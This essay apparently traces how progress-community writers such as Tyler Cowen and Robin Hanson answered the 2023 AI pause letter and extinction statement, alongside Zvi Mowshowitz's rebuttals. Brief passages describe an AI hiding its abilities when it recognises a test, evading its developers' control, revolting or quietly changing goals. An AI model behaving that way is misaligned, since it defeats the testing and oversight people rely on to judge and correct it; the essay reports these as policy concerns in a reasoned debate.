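# How the progress community responded to the 2023 AI pause letter and extinction statement

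## The two documents and the community that answered them

In spring 2023, two non-profits published short public warnings about artificial intelligence. In March, the Future of Life Institute, which works on large-scale risks from technology, released "Pause Giant AI Experiments", an open letter asking AI companies to stop training their most powerful models for at least six months. On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group in San Francisco, released the "Statement on AI Risk", a single sentence that places the danger of human extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

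Both documents draw on the idea of existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The underlying technical problem is alignment, which means making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Misalignment is more worrying in more capable systems, so the debate centres on frontier models, the most capable ones at a given time. In March 2023 the frontier model was GPT-4, which OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had released on the 14th.

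The people who replied included members of the progress community, a loose network of writers, researchers, founders and funders who study and promote scientific, technological and economic progress. They wanted more technology sooner, which made them an awkward audience for a request to stop. They disagreed with one another about both documents.

### What the pause letter asked for

The central request in the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) was that all AI labs immediately stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for "at least 6 months". The request covered only training, the long and costly computing run in which a model learns from data, so companies could keep selling and refining their existing products. The institute's staff wrote the text after consulting the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI-focused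 organisations. According to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), everyone else who signed learned of the letter only when the institute approached them.

The letter's threshold is vague. Kahn (2023) pointed out in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, on the morning of the release, that the letter does not define the "power" of a model. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher whose work the letter cites, made a similar complaint in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. The institute replied in its FAQs that the total computation in a training run is a good proxy, and that a pause could apply above some computing threshold. It proposed no figure, and someone would have had to set one before any company could comply with or exceed it.

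Even supporters of the letter expected little direct benefit from a six-month pause. Zvi Mowshowitz supported the proposal in *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter*, but he thought companies would keep gathering data and improving their methods, then train their next model six months later and get a better one. He valued the pause as practice, because labs that had coordinated once on something small might manage it again when it mattered. He also considered the objection that computing power would accumulate during a pause, a problem known as hardware overhang, and could allow a sudden jump in capability when training resumed. He judged six months too short for this to matter much.

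The institute wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable" and to cover "all key actors", but did not explain how anyone would verify it. If the labs could not arrange this quickly, governments "should step in and institute a moratorium". In the comments under a copy of *FLI open letter* on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, one person refused to sign, mainly for fear of what governments would do with this vague and sizeable new power. The same person would have signed a narrower text that argued only for the pause.

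The letter also described what should happen before training resumed. During the pause, labs and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols, with outside experts auditing compliance, and any system that followed the protocols should be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Criminal courts use that standard for convictions. A footnote cites the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, as legal precedent, but those principles are much weaker, requiring only that systems pose no "unreasonable safety risk". Elsewhere in the letter, the institute added the condition that developers be confident that a powerful system's effects "will be positive" and its risks manageable.

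Mowshowitz thought this burden of proof "not so far from a de facto ban". He would have required certainty that a new system could be contained and posed no existential risk, without considering its general social benefits. The LessWrong commenter who wanted a narrower text also doubted that any protocol could ensure safety beyond a reasonable doubt, which led someone else to observe that "at least" six months can mean an indefinite pause. The text permits that reading because it has no provision for what happens if the protocols do not exist after six months, and the institute conceded in its FAQs that the wider work would take longer than that.

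The letter's precedents also leave it unclear whether the pause was meant to be temporary or lasting. It lists human cloning, changes to the human germline, gain-of-function research (which can make pathogens more dangerous in order to study them) and eugenics as technologies that society has paused, but several of those pauses are closer to lasting bans. In the FAQs, the institute preferred the example of the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists who had halted some recombinant DNA experiments agreed on safety rules and then resumed work.

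Alongside the pause, the institute wanted a good deal of new machinery:

- regulators dedicated to AI;
- tracking of highly capable systems and of large pools of computing power;
- watermarks and other means of telling real content from synthetic and of tracing leaked models;
- a system of auditing and certification;
- legal liability for harm that AI causes;
- public money for technical safety research;
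- well-funded institutions to cope with economic and political disruption, "especially to democracy".

Mowshowitz took this passage for boilerplate and expected the standard reply that regulation never works out the way its sponsors want. That reply has its academic basis in public choice, which uses economics to study how politicians, officials and interest groups behave and to predict how regulation works in practice. Tyler Cowen, one of the progress community's founders, teaches at George Mason University in Virginia, which has long specialised in public choice.

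Most of the letter's argument consists of four rhetorical questions, about machines that flood the public with propaganda, the automation of all jobs "including the fulfilling ones", nonhuman minds that might replace people, and the loss of control of civilisation. Mowshowitz objected that propaganda and unemployment are different problems from human displacement and need different remedies. He was also sure that the institute had combined them deliberately, because a pause in training was the only available step that would help with either.

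The letter's mixture of concerns attracted a wide range of both signers and critics. Emily Bender, a University of Washington linguist who co-wrote the first paper the letter cites, replied that the harms she had written about had "never been about 'too powerful AI'" and came instead from concentrated power, oppression and damage to the information and natural environments. Mowshowitz objected that no new technology with wide social effects could pass a test of proven net benefit. His complaint matters more for the progress community, because a rule that would halt AI for threatening jobs is hard to confine to AI, since mechanical looms and tractors threatened jobs too.

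### Dates, signatures and false names

The letter is dated 22 March 2023, eight days after GPT-4 came out. The Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) counts from that date, putting the six-month mark at 22 September. The public did not see the letter until about a week after 22 March, because the institute was collecting signatures under a press embargo. Stein-Perlman (2023), in *FLI open letter*, posted a copy to an online forum at 04:04 on Wednesday 29 March. Writing in TIME that day, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky referred to a letter "published today". Vice's *The Open Letter to Stop ‘Dangerous’ AI Race Is a Huge Mess* gives Tuesday instead. Both probably refer to the same night, since 4 a.m. UTC on Wednesday is still Tuesday evening in California.

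The embargo failed when copies spread on social media before the institute was ready. The sign-up form added names to the public list without checking them first. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Bill Gates appeared near the top, and impostors also signed as Xi Jinping and Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist. Anthony Aguirre of the institute told Gorrell, in *Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today*, that the Altman and Gates signatures were fake and that his staff had tightened their checks. Altman's name then appeared again, along with that of the rapper Ja Rule. The institute froze the visible list at a little over 1,100 names but kept collecting signatures.

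That freeze probably explains why the reported signature counts differ so much. Kahn counted over 1,100 on 29 March, and Reuters reported more than 1,800 by Friday 31 March. That same Friday, Akhil (2023), in *Future of Life Institute Newsletter*, claimed over 30,000. The smaller figures seem to cover only the signatures on display, and the larger one all those submitted. In September the institute still put the total at more than 30,000, and the counter on its page now stands at 31,810, so nearly everyone who signed seems to have done so within days.

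The institute vouched individually for only the names near the top, so the total is a better measure of public interest than of expert opinion. Even genuine signatories could be lukewarm about the letter. Emad Mostaque, then head of the image-generation company Stability AI, signed it but later wrote that he did not think a six-month pause was the best idea.

On 12 April the institute added a paper of policy recommendations, *Policymaking in the Pause*. That spring Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern neural-network research, left Google and began to speak publicly about the danger of AI. He was later listed first among the signatories of the extinction statement.

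### Twenty-two words

The statement of 30 May reads in full: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." It proposes no policy, does not mention jobs or propaganda, and leaves open how heavily a "global priority" should weigh against other aims, including economic growth.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, told Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*, that the statement was brief because the main message can get lost in a longer text and "people might object to small details." According to its preamble, the center's *Statement on AI Risk* was meant to make severe risks easier to talk about and let the experts who take them seriously see how many others do. An announcement on LessWrong, *Statement on AI Extinction*, described the same aim in terms of the Overton window, the range of opinions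 people can voice in public without seeming extreme.

The Center for AI Safety had less trouble with its list of signatories, whom it confirmed by email or personal contact, according to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). They included Hinton, Bengio and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but no leader from Meta. Altman had complained that the pause letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". The statement he now signed was a single sentence that gave no technical detail and did not call for a pause. Meyer suspected that it appealed to company leaders because it made their technology sound powerful without restricting them.

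Hendrycks and Meyer both describe, from opposite sides, how easy it is to sign a short text without demands. A signature on such a text shows that the signer believes there is a danger, but very little about which policies they support. Someone could sign the statement and reject the pause letter without contradicting themselves. It is just as hard to infer someone's views from their not signing the pause letter, since Yudkowsky declined to sign on the grounds that it asked for too little.

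By early June the Center for AI Safety reported hundreds of signatories from more than two dozen countries, including China and Russia. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, shared the statement and wrote that his government was "looking very carefully at this". The Center also pointed to a change of tone in Washington, where the White House press secretary had laughed at the idea of extinction from AI a few months earlier and a new federal research plan now called for work on existential risk. The Center was reporting on its own campaign and did not show that either document had caused the change.

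### The progress community

The community took its name from "We Need a New Science of Progress", a July 2019 essay in *The Atlantic* by Patrick Collison, who runs the payments company Stripe, and Cowen, an economist and blogger. By progress they meant the "economic, technological, scientific, cultural, and organizational advancement" that has raised living standards over the past two centuries. In the excerpt Cowen posted as Marginal Revolution's *We need a new science of progress* (2019), they complained that no broad intellectual movement existed to understand this process or to pursue "the deeper goal of speeding it up", and they proposed a discipline called Progress Studies. The policy analyst Adam Thierer, in the Technology Liberation Front's *What is Progress Studies* (2019), highlighted their practical plan to study successful people and institutions and to draw up policies from what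 they learned. He doubted that the result would be an exact science but thought it worth attempting.

Writers and projects gathered quickly. Collison kept a public list of them, which includes the online magazine *Works in Progress* and Matt Clancy's newsletter on the economics of innovation. Jason Crawford had already started The Roots of Progress, a blog on the history of technology, in 2017. It grew into an institute that now runs a fellowship for writers, an annual conference and an online forum, with Collison and Cowen as advisers.

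Crawford dislikes the academic sound of "progress studies" and prefers to speak of a community or a movement. In *The EA-Progress Studies War is Here, and It's a Constructive Dialogue!*, an exchange of letters with Collier, the editor of *Asterisk* magazine, he sorted its members into several strands. Some are more or less libertarian and treat economic growth as a moral imperative. Left-leaning "supply-side progressives" want the state to help produce more of what people need. On the right, advocates of "American dynamism" favour companies that build for the national interest. Other strands form around a cause. Housing reformers want cities to allow more building, people in metascience want to improve the institutions that fund and conduct research, and ecomodernists look to technology and growth to solve environmental problems. According to Crawford, they all believe that science, technology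 and growth are good and that the world should have more of them.

That gives little basis for agreement on a question like AI. A libertarian and a supply-side progressive can agree that a city needs more houses and still disagree about whether a government should require licenses for AI training runs.

Crawford defined his movement largely by contrast with effective altruism, which uses evidence and reasoning to do the most good and many of whose members prioritize existential risk. He wrote that effective altruists worry about what could go wrong with a new technology, while progress people are excited about what could go right. Effective altruists also tend to see progress as nearly impossible to stop, but he thinks it is fragile and has died out in most periods of history. They are willing to put a number on almost anything, including the probability that AI ends in catastrophe. Progress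 people more often invoke Knightian uncertainty, which is so deep that no meaningful probability can be assigned.

Clara Collier, the editor, thought the contrast was exaggerated. She replied that many effective altruists are at heart "temporarily embarrassed techno-optimists" whose fears are about a few technologies, such as advanced AI and gene synthesis. Jason Crawford's funding supports her view to some extent. Crawford, of Roots of Progress, says he has received grants from both the free-market Mercatus Center and Open Philanthropy, which Collier describes as the biggest funder in effective altruism. He was also writing after the quarrel over AI had begun (he mentions the crowd that burned a driverless Waymo car in San Francisco in early 2024), and the quarrel may have sharpened the differences he saw.

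The progress community has no membership list, so any judgement of what it thought depends on whom one counts. Here, "core members" are the people who wrote the 2019 essay, those who run the organisations and magazines that grew up around it, and those who regularly write for them about progress as a cause. "Affiliated" economists and funders contribute research or money to that work but have their main post or reputation elsewhere. "Allies at the edge" share the enthusiasm for technology and growth but have no standing role in the community's institutions. One of these is the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who is not always welcome. The line under the headline of Collier and Crawford's exchange expresses the hope that he will not read it "and polarize everyone again". Writers whose first allegiance is to effective altruism or AI safety, such as Yudkowsky, fall outside the community,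 even if they share friends and funders with it.

Cowen is a core member of the progress community by any definition. He had stated his position on AI risk a few days before the letter became public, and he then circulated arguments against the letter so quickly that Mowshowitz called him the "de facto opposition leader".

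## Tyler Cowen's case against a pause

On 27 March 2023, two days before the pause letter's public release, Cowen argued against slowing AI in "Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history", an essay on Marginal Revolution, the economics blog he co-founded. After the letter came out, he added "The permanent pause?", a short post that consists mostly of questions. He made two independent arguments, explaining in the essay why he wanted AI to go ahead and in the post why he doubted that anyone could run a pause competently.

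Cowen had been optimistic about AI for some time. In an interview with the magazine *The Point* before GPT-4 came out, he predicted that within about two years AI would write half of all computer code, "the boring half", and that people would soon have a tutor in nearly every subject. He had never believed that AI would destroy the world. In an excerpt titled *Tyler Cowen* on The Book Haven, a Stanford blog, he argued that the software could not act on the physical world in the necessary way and did not think, since it was only "a predictive language model". Such arguments weaken as models improve. Cowen did not repeat them in the March essay, where he called AI a "truly major, transformational technological advance".

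### The essay of 27 March

Cowen (2023) began by arguing that most living Americans have always been in a bubble "outside of history". Their country has dominated much of the world and kept them fairly safe, and they have seen no "truly radical technological change". He thought AI was now ending the technological calm, while Ukraine and Taiwan were straining the geopolitical calm. He expected panic, disorientation and large swings in people's fortunes, but thought the good from AI would considerably outweigh the bad.

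Cowen then addressed the argument for caution that nobody would board a plane without knowing whether it could land. He replied that staying on the ground was not an option, because the old stability would end whatever anyone decided about AI. A society that did nothing would go through the upheaval anyway and "quite possibly get nothing in return".

The economics writer Noah Smith (2023) called the essay very good the next day but rejected its premise, because he thought the world had already seen more than a decade of radical technological change. Mowshowitz, who answered the essay almost paragraph by paragraph, also doubted the premise. He had grown up with rotary telephones, and the spring of 2020 had felt to him like living in history.

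However, Cowen's argument doesn't depend on the past calm, only on the claim that the coming decades will be turbulent with or without a pause. His case for that claim has a gap, since the technological calm is ending mainly because of AI, which a pause would slow. (He mentioned biomedicine as another possible cause and set it aside.) If companies or governments could hold AI back, some of the upheaval would arrive later or more gradually. So his claim that the calm will end "anyway" also depends on the belief that nobody can hold AI back for long.

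Mowshowitz accepted much of that. He agreed that lasting stasis was impossible, and he had no hope of preventing GPT-5. But if everyone will have to board some plane eventually, he said, he would work on aircraft safety first. Even if Cowen is right that AI development can't be held off forever, its timing may still matter, and a six-month pause concerns only the timing.

Cowen's main precedent for AI was the printing press. He credited it with making the scientific and industrial revolutions possible, but acknowledged that it also spread the writings of Lenin, Hitler and Mao and, together with other innovations, helped bring on Europe's wars of religion. Anyone replaying history would still take it "in a heartbeat", he wrote, because the alternative was poverty and squalor. He made the same point about fire, imagining a cautious ancestor who objects that everything will burn. Nobody at the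 start could have foreseen where either would lead, and he recommended "radical agnosticism" about AI for the same reason.

Mowshowitz agreed with Cowen about printing, fire and almost every other invention of the past ten thousand years. He even thought that most of the technologies societies have suppressed would have been good to have. But he regarded all of these as tools that people control, and he expected AI to become an intelligence stronger and faster than the people who built it. Cowen's precedents are also little help in deciding whether to risk human extinction, because Europeans survived the wars of religion and their descendants enjoyed the benefits of print. Cowen answered that extinction is a "distant possibility", like every other specific future anyone might imagine.

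Cowen expected AI to provide cheap and plentiful intelligence and help against other existential risks, among other gains. He also hoped it would extend American dominance "just a bit more", which he considered critically important. Americans led the field in 2023, and he saw no case for waiting and getting a "more Chinese" version of the alignment problem. He briefly dismissed international agreement, because countries could not revive the World Trade Organization, make the United Nations work or stop the war in Ukraine. This short passage is important to his argument because it gives the missing reason for thinking that AI will arrive regardless, which is that someone else will continue if Americans stop.

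Mowshowitz replied that people worried about AI had been warning against this kind of race for decades, and that having a rival does not change how dangerous the technology is. He gave a hypothetical example in which building advanced AI quickly in America carries a 50% chance of killing everyone and leaving it to China carries a 75% chance. America might then have to go first, he argued, but it should do so with a heavy heart, and nobody should treat the 50% as if it were close to zero. He added that assuming a deal is impossible would make the race faster and less safe. The diplomatic failures Cowen cited do show that agreement is hard, but Cowen gave no separate reason to think that an agreement on AI would be as hard as ending a war.

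Near the end of the essay, Cowen asked what kind of civilisation turns away from more intelligence, and wondered whether one with so little self-confidence might perish with or without AI. "We should take the plunge", he wrote, and added that Americans already had.

Many in the progress community would find this appealing, since they have long complained that the United States blocks new houses, clean energy and medicines out of timidity. Mowshowitz made the same complaint in his reply. He would have welcomed more intelligence in people or their children, but he opposed creating alien minds that nobody knows how to control. He answered the question about what kind of civilisation would refuse by saying it was one that wanted to survive. Cowen's appeal to confidence works only for people who already think AI will add to human intelligence rather than compete with it.

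### "The permanent pause?"

In his Marginal Revolution post *The permanent pause?*, Cowen quoted the letter's list of new institutions, such as regulators, audits and the tracking of computing power, but skipped its request for a six-month pause. He acknowledged that few people oppose most of these institutions. He complained that the signatories seemed to have no idea how governments would produce them, and that the letter lacked "even a peripheral awareness" of public choice.

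Cowen first asked whether regulation works well even in fields simpler than AI. He also asked whether the new regulator would be "as good as the CDC", a sarcastic reference to the federal public health agency, which many Americans blamed for mistakes during the Covid pandemic. Mowshowitz put the poor record of regulation at the top of his list of reasonable objections to the letter. But he noted that regulators are rather good at slowing things down, which could be what is needed here, and he thought some AI regulator was coming anyway.

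His main reply was that Cowen had misread the request. The institute was first asking companies to stop voluntarily. By his count, at most four of them could train anything beyond GPT-4 in the next six months, and they could agree to stop without a new federal agency or a majority in Congress.

That is a good defence of the six-month pause, but it does little to answer Cowen's doubts about what was supposed to follow. The institute also wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs failed to act quickly, and it wanted the new regulators in either case. Mowshowitz conceded that enforcing prohibitions over many years would have very serious downsides and would lock in the companies already ahead. He also did not expect the labs to agree.

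Cowen also asked how long all this would take, and invited readers to consider how Congress handles foreign policy, the debt ceiling and reform of building permits. Mowshowitz saw a long delay as a reason to start early, because if institutions need years to form, a country that waits for clear danger will have them too late. He defended the six-month pause as a compromise, arguing that six weeks would accomplish nothing and nobody would agree to six years.

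This is a persuasive answer to "why now?" But Cowen's question also bears on a problem the institute conceded in its FAQs, that the institutions would take longer than the six-month pause to build. If training resumed on schedule, most of the institutions would not exist yet.

The title of the post comes from an old Washington saying that Cowen quoted, that in politics "there is nothing so permanent as the temporary". He gave no examples, but public choice theory could explain why temporary restrictions last. Officials take the blame for accidents they allow but seldom for benefits they prevent, and established companies profit from rules that keep newcomers out. Mowshowitz objected that temporary government programmes may well become permanent, but a voluntary pause is not a government programme. Each lab in a voluntary pause would gain by restarting before its rivals, so the pause would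 be more likely to collapse early than to last forever.

A pause could also become long because its supporters were never satisfied. Asked when it would be safe to resume, Mowshowitz wanted "a bunch of highly robust checks" showing that systems were nowhere near a dangerous threshold, though he did not require mathematical proof. Nobody in 2023 could say when such checks would exist, and someone who takes extinction seriously has good reason not to lower the standard just because a deadline has arrived.

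Cowen asked whether the signatories had thought about America's duty to stay ahead of hostile powers. The institute had asked for a pause by "all key actors" but named no country. Mowshowitz replied that a lead that six months could erase was not worth much. He also argued that training is the most promising stage at which to seek limits, abroad as well as at home, because a large training run is slow and expensive and needs specialised equipment and scarce expertise. Almost anyone can build on a model that already exists, so rules about later stages would be much easier for China or a rogue group to ignore. He was defending only a short pause, and granted that a longer one would need careful thought, especially if it might not hold.

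Cowen's most interesting question was what it would mean to stop progress while continuing to improve safety testing, and whether the two can be separated. He gave it only two sentences, but the difficulty is real. Researchers learn about the dangers of capable systems largely by studying those systems, and many of the methods that make a model easier to control also make it more useful. In its letter, the institute partly answered this by asking labs to turn their research to making existing systems safer, more accurate and easier to interpret, which would have allowed years of work on models at the level of GPT-4.

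The testing of GPT-4 gives some support to each side. Before the release, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, looked for signs that the model could pose an existential threat. Mowshowitz considered this a valuable rehearsal but a poor test. ARC had worked with a substantially less capable version than the final one, and less than two weeks after the release OpenAI gave the model plug-ins, which connect it to other software. A much better test would have cost a tiny fraction of what training cost. Testing could therefore have improved a lot without a larger model, contrary to what Cowen implied. But Mowshowitz also feared that a truly dangerous model might recognise a test and hide its abilities. Cowen's doubt holds up on this point, because testers cannot get much practice at detecting such deception with models too weak to attempt it.

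Cowen ended by calling the lack of "concrete, practicable recommendations" a sign that the signatories were "not so very good at predicting the future". Mowshowitz compared this to refusing to call for a ceasefire until the parties have settled their future trade agreements. He also thought the letter did recommend something concrete, namely not doing "the exact thing that most makes things worse". When Cowen complained on Twitter about the campaign's political appeal, Mowshowitz likened him to a venture capitalist who decides that people who are bad at marketing must be bad at everything. Cowen's closing remark is the weakest part of his post, because a letter of a page and a half is poor evidence about anyone's forecasting. His complaint about missing detail is fairer for the permanent institutions, because the detail determines whether they would do any good.

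### Alignment grants and a podcast

Although he opposed a pause, Cowen supported "constructive work on the problem of alignment" in the March essay and mentioned that he had funded some of it through Emergent Ventures, the grant programme he runs at the Mercatus Center. He did not name the recipients or the sums. He described such work as the kind of improvement that people make to every technology, so the grants fit his general outlook and are not a sign of special alarm. His objection to the pause letter was to giving governments power over training.

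He returned to that theme in May 2023 on EconTalk, the economist Russ Roberts's podcast. According to the episode description, he argued that the "worriers" need a more convincing case and are too willing to reduce freedom and empower the state over a risk that is "far from certain". Cowen (2023) reposted the description without correction in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*.

Cowen's request for a better case is hard to reconcile with his March essay, where he wrote that "arguing back" on the worriers' chosen terms was the wrong response because nobody can foresee such futures. If he believes that, he has little use for a better argument about them. His complaint about state power has proved much more durable and runs through most of what he has written about AI regulation since.

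### What Cowen said in 2025 and 2026

By 2025 Cowen was making his own forecasts, and they were modest. In February, Cowen (2025) based his argument in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* on cost disease. Sectors whose productivity hardly grows tend to take up a larger share of the economy over time, because their costs rise while other things get cheaper. In the United States, government runs or subsidises many of these sectors, and Cowen expected them to adopt AI slowly and use it badly.

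By June 2026, Cowen had estimated that human bottlenecks would limit AI's effect to raising annual growth from about 2% to about 2.5%, in a keynote talk publicised by New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026). He still called AI "plan A" for avoiding a fiscal crisis, and still expected it to disorient many people and leave some of the old high-status winners worse off. In May he had told Fortune that the main difficulty would be adjusting to a new reality rather than mass unemployment (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Top economist Tyler Cowen on the biggest problem of the AI age*).

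An extra half a percentage point of annual growth would make an economy about 28% larger after fifty years than it would otherwise have been. But starting that extra growth six months late would leave output only about a quarter of 1% lower than on the original schedule. On Cowen's own later figures, then, the case against a six-month pause has to depend on the belief that the pause would last longer than planned or that rivals would exploit it. Slow adoption by hospitals and government offices also offers little reassurance about existential risk, since a system could escape its developers' control long before most of the economy had learned to use it.

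In 2026 Cowen also signed a petition. Ryan Bourne of the Cato Institute described it as a statement by hundreds of economists, AI researchers and technology figures, including the left-wing Nobel laureates Paul Krugman and Joseph Stiglitz. The signatories agreed that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years, and that this could bring "untold riches" along with large-scale job displacement. The petition was circulating by mid-July, when *Economics Links, 7/19/2026* (Kling 2026) listed it. Displacement is compatible with Cowen's view on unemployment if displaced workers find other jobs. But a statement about the next ten years of AI departs somewhat from his position in March 2023, when he wrote that no one is good at predicting even the medium-term results of such technologies.

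His picture of regulation had also become more detailed. In March 2026, in Marginal Revolution's *What the recent dust-up means for AI regulation*, he warned against supposing that "laissez-faire reigns" in the United States because Congress had passed no law on foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products are built on. General liability law applied to AI companies, a few states had passed their own laws, and the major labs kept the national security establishment informed of their progress. He called this "off the books" soft regulation. This arrangement avoids the permanent agency he feared in 2023, but it falls well short of what the letter's signatories wanted, since outsiders cannot audit an informal understanding between companies and security officials.

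In the summer of 2026, Cowen was as sure as ever that AI would keep advancing. When a friend asked what could stop or significantly slow it, he answered "Not much." Situational Awareness, an AI-focused hedge fund, had just lost $35 billion in two weeks, and he thought one or more of the big AI companies might go bankrupt. But he expected the foundations of AI to outlast a crash, just as Amazon, eBay and Google kept growing after the dot-com crash. He now attributed AI's continued advance mostly to the logic of the technology itself, whereas in 2023 he had pointed mainly to foreign rivals and a world that was already changing.

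Cowen had also started asking people who fear AI to name investments that would pay off if they were right. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.*, replied that the investment advice he had received from people worried about safety was mostly bullish, and that tips such as "buy Nvidia" (the leading maker of AI chips) had paid off well. That is a reasonable answer, because someone can expect AI to become immensely powerful and valuable and fear it for that reason. Markets are also a poor test of whether AI will end humanity, because no one could collect on a bet that it will.

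In September 2026, the head of Anthropic wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing "drastically fast" since about the summer (Amodei 2026). He argued that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks could keep up. Cowen's 2023 questions about Congress hardly apply to a company that slows itself down, but his question about rivals applies in full.

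In a post on 22 October, Cowen still argued that AI could go without much regulation for now, because overregulation would have "decades, maybe centuries, to catch up", as EconoTimes' *Tyler Cowen Says AI Rules May Overreach* (2026) reported. EconoTimes noted that he offered no data and did not say how much oversight would be too little. His argument is plausible for harms that a country can repair later, but much less so for extinction, which would leave no chance to regulate later.

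## Other economists and writers who opposed a pause or dismissed the danger

Cowen opposed the pause letter but refused to predict where AI would lead. Most other prominent opponents did make predictions, and several thought the danger was small. Some were responding to the letter, and others to the general fear that AI will kill everyone. Noah Smith had tried to rebut that fear three weeks before the letter came out.

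### Robin Hanson

Robin Hanson, Cowen's fellow economist at George Mason, opposed the letter from the start. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, he saw little risk from artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do roughly everything a human mind can) and noted that only an indefinite pause could "ensure safety". He also polled his Twitter followers, and most opposed the letter too.

Hanson's point about an indefinite pause follows from the letter's standard of safety beyond a reasonable doubt, because he thought people knew almost nothing about the AIs that might one day cause serious trouble. Six months of writing rules could not supply that knowledge. Yudkowsky concluded that the world should shut down AI research, while Hanson concluded that people should wait until the problems were concrete enough to understand.

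He gave his reasons in mid-April in *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (Quillette, 2023), a reply to both the letter and Yudkowsky. He expected AI to develop under "lawful capitalism", and to change fast but mostly gradually. Many organisations would supply many AIs, and competition and the law would push them to sell products that behaved well. An AI's values would be roughly those that its makers and customers chose. If they chose badly, most of the harm would fall on them, so they would have good reason to keep testing. He compared the worst failures to military coups, or to managers who steal from a firm's owners, and thought these seldom threaten the rest of the world. Where outsiders might suffer more than the company, he favoured extending liability law and perhaps making companies carry insurance.

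The institute had also asked for legal liability, so the two sides differed mainly on whether liability would be enough. Liability works when someone survives to sue and the company can pay. A company can lose no more than it owns, so it has too little reason to avoid a disaster that would do far more damage than that to everyone else. Hanson's case therefore depends on his judgement that such disasters are very unlikely.

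To support that judgement, he went through the common fears about AI. On jobs, he divided the world into three groups: AIs, the owners of AIs and of the things AIs need, and everyone else. As AI becomes more valuable, the first two groups should grow richer relative to the third, which includes almost everyone alive today. If this happened suddenly, most people could lose their livelihoods, and without enough charity they might starve. He proposed insurance that would pay out from a worldwide portfolio of AI-related assets, but only if AI suddenly took most jobs. He preferred this to a basic income funded by local taxes because the AI economy might be spread very unevenly around the world.

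On violent AI revolt, he asked why working adults do not kill the retired and take their property. He thought the reason was less altruism than fear of punishment and fear that a first seizure would make a second easier, with the original winners as its victims. AIs would face the same deterrents. But deterrence requires that humans remain strong enough to punish AIs. Workers also expect to retire one day, while no AI expects to become human.

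Hanson most firmly dismissed the fear known as "foom", in which a single AI finds a way to improve itself so quickly that it overpowers everyone. He put the chance well below 1%. The scenario requires a sudden leap in technology that improves a very wide range of abilities and stays secret within one project. It also requires owners who test a very profitable system heavily and still do not notice that its goals have changed.

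Hanson made a stranger argument in *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, posted on the blog Overcoming Bias the same month. Human cultures have changed at roughly the pace of technology and the economy, and he expected that pace to rise more than fiftyfold within about a century. People alive today might then share the world with descendants whose values they find alien, whether or not anyone builds AI. He worried that language models had given the public an unusually vivid view of the future, and that people would vote against that future, as he thought they had voted against nuclear energy fifty years earlier. They might then vote against later big changes too, until progress stopped.

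One reader replied that "all humans die" seems an important difference between the two futures. Hanson acknowledged that a single all-conquering AI would be less likely to respect the property of obsolete humans. He also asked readers how sure they were that fast-changing human descendants would not kill the generations before them. That possibility is a reason to worry about both futures, and it doesn't make AI less worrying.

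The extinction statement does not seem to have changed his mind. In June, George Mason University's *Can We Stop Runaway AI* (2023) publicised his comment to *The New Yorker* that AI would not be able "to push a button and destroy the universe."

### Jobs, foresight and China

The economist Adam Ozimek, answering the letter's question about automation, opposed halting a technology to protect jobs. Mowshowitz strongly agreed that a pause mostly meant to save jobs would be a terrible proposal, but he thought the letter was about something else. Ozimek's objection is narrow and hard to answer because it doesn't depend on any view about whether AI could kill people.

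In 2026 Noah Smith made a fuller version of the same argument. After a friend asked him to sign "We Must Act Now", apparently the petition that Cowen signed, he explained in his newsletter, Noahpinion, why he would not. The petition called for steering AI "in a direction that complements humans", an idea Smith associated with the economist Daron Acemoglu. Smith replied that inventors cannot tell in advance whether a technology will replace workers or help them. James Watt could not have foreseen most uses of steam power in 1765, and Hinton predicted the end of human radiologists shortly before their hiring and pay boomed. Smith added that employment rates for people aged 20 to 24 and 25 to 54 were about the same as before ChatGPT. Such broad figures can miss losses in particular occupations, but they give little support for halting AI development to protect jobs.

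James Pethokoukis, whose newsletter *Faster, Please!* favours faster technological progress, also responded to the letter in *No to the AI Pause* (2023). Two days before the letter's release, he had written that generative AI might end half a century of slow productivity growth. In his response, he asked how the pandemic would have gone if someone had paused research on mRNA vaccines in the late 2010s, and whether a pause in atomic research in the 1930s would have prolonged the Pacific war into 1946. He assumed the signatories were sincere. His main fear was that their "better-safe-than-sorry" principle would one day justify a permanent pause, well before anyone built AGI.

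The vaccine is a good example of the harm caution can do. The bomb is an awkward example because, although it may have shortened a war, it also created a lasting danger of the kind the signatories had in mind. Pethokoukis quoted Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who expected the first country with AGI to enjoy an advantage like America's brief nuclear monopoly. If AGI will be that powerful, the reason to worry about losing control of it is as strong as the reason to want it first.

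In the same issue he interviewed Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that had recently published Castro's principles for regulating AI without harming innovation. Castro said China would not stop in any scenario. He also thought work on AI's risks could proceed alongside development, so a pause would mainly delay benefits in fields like health care and education.

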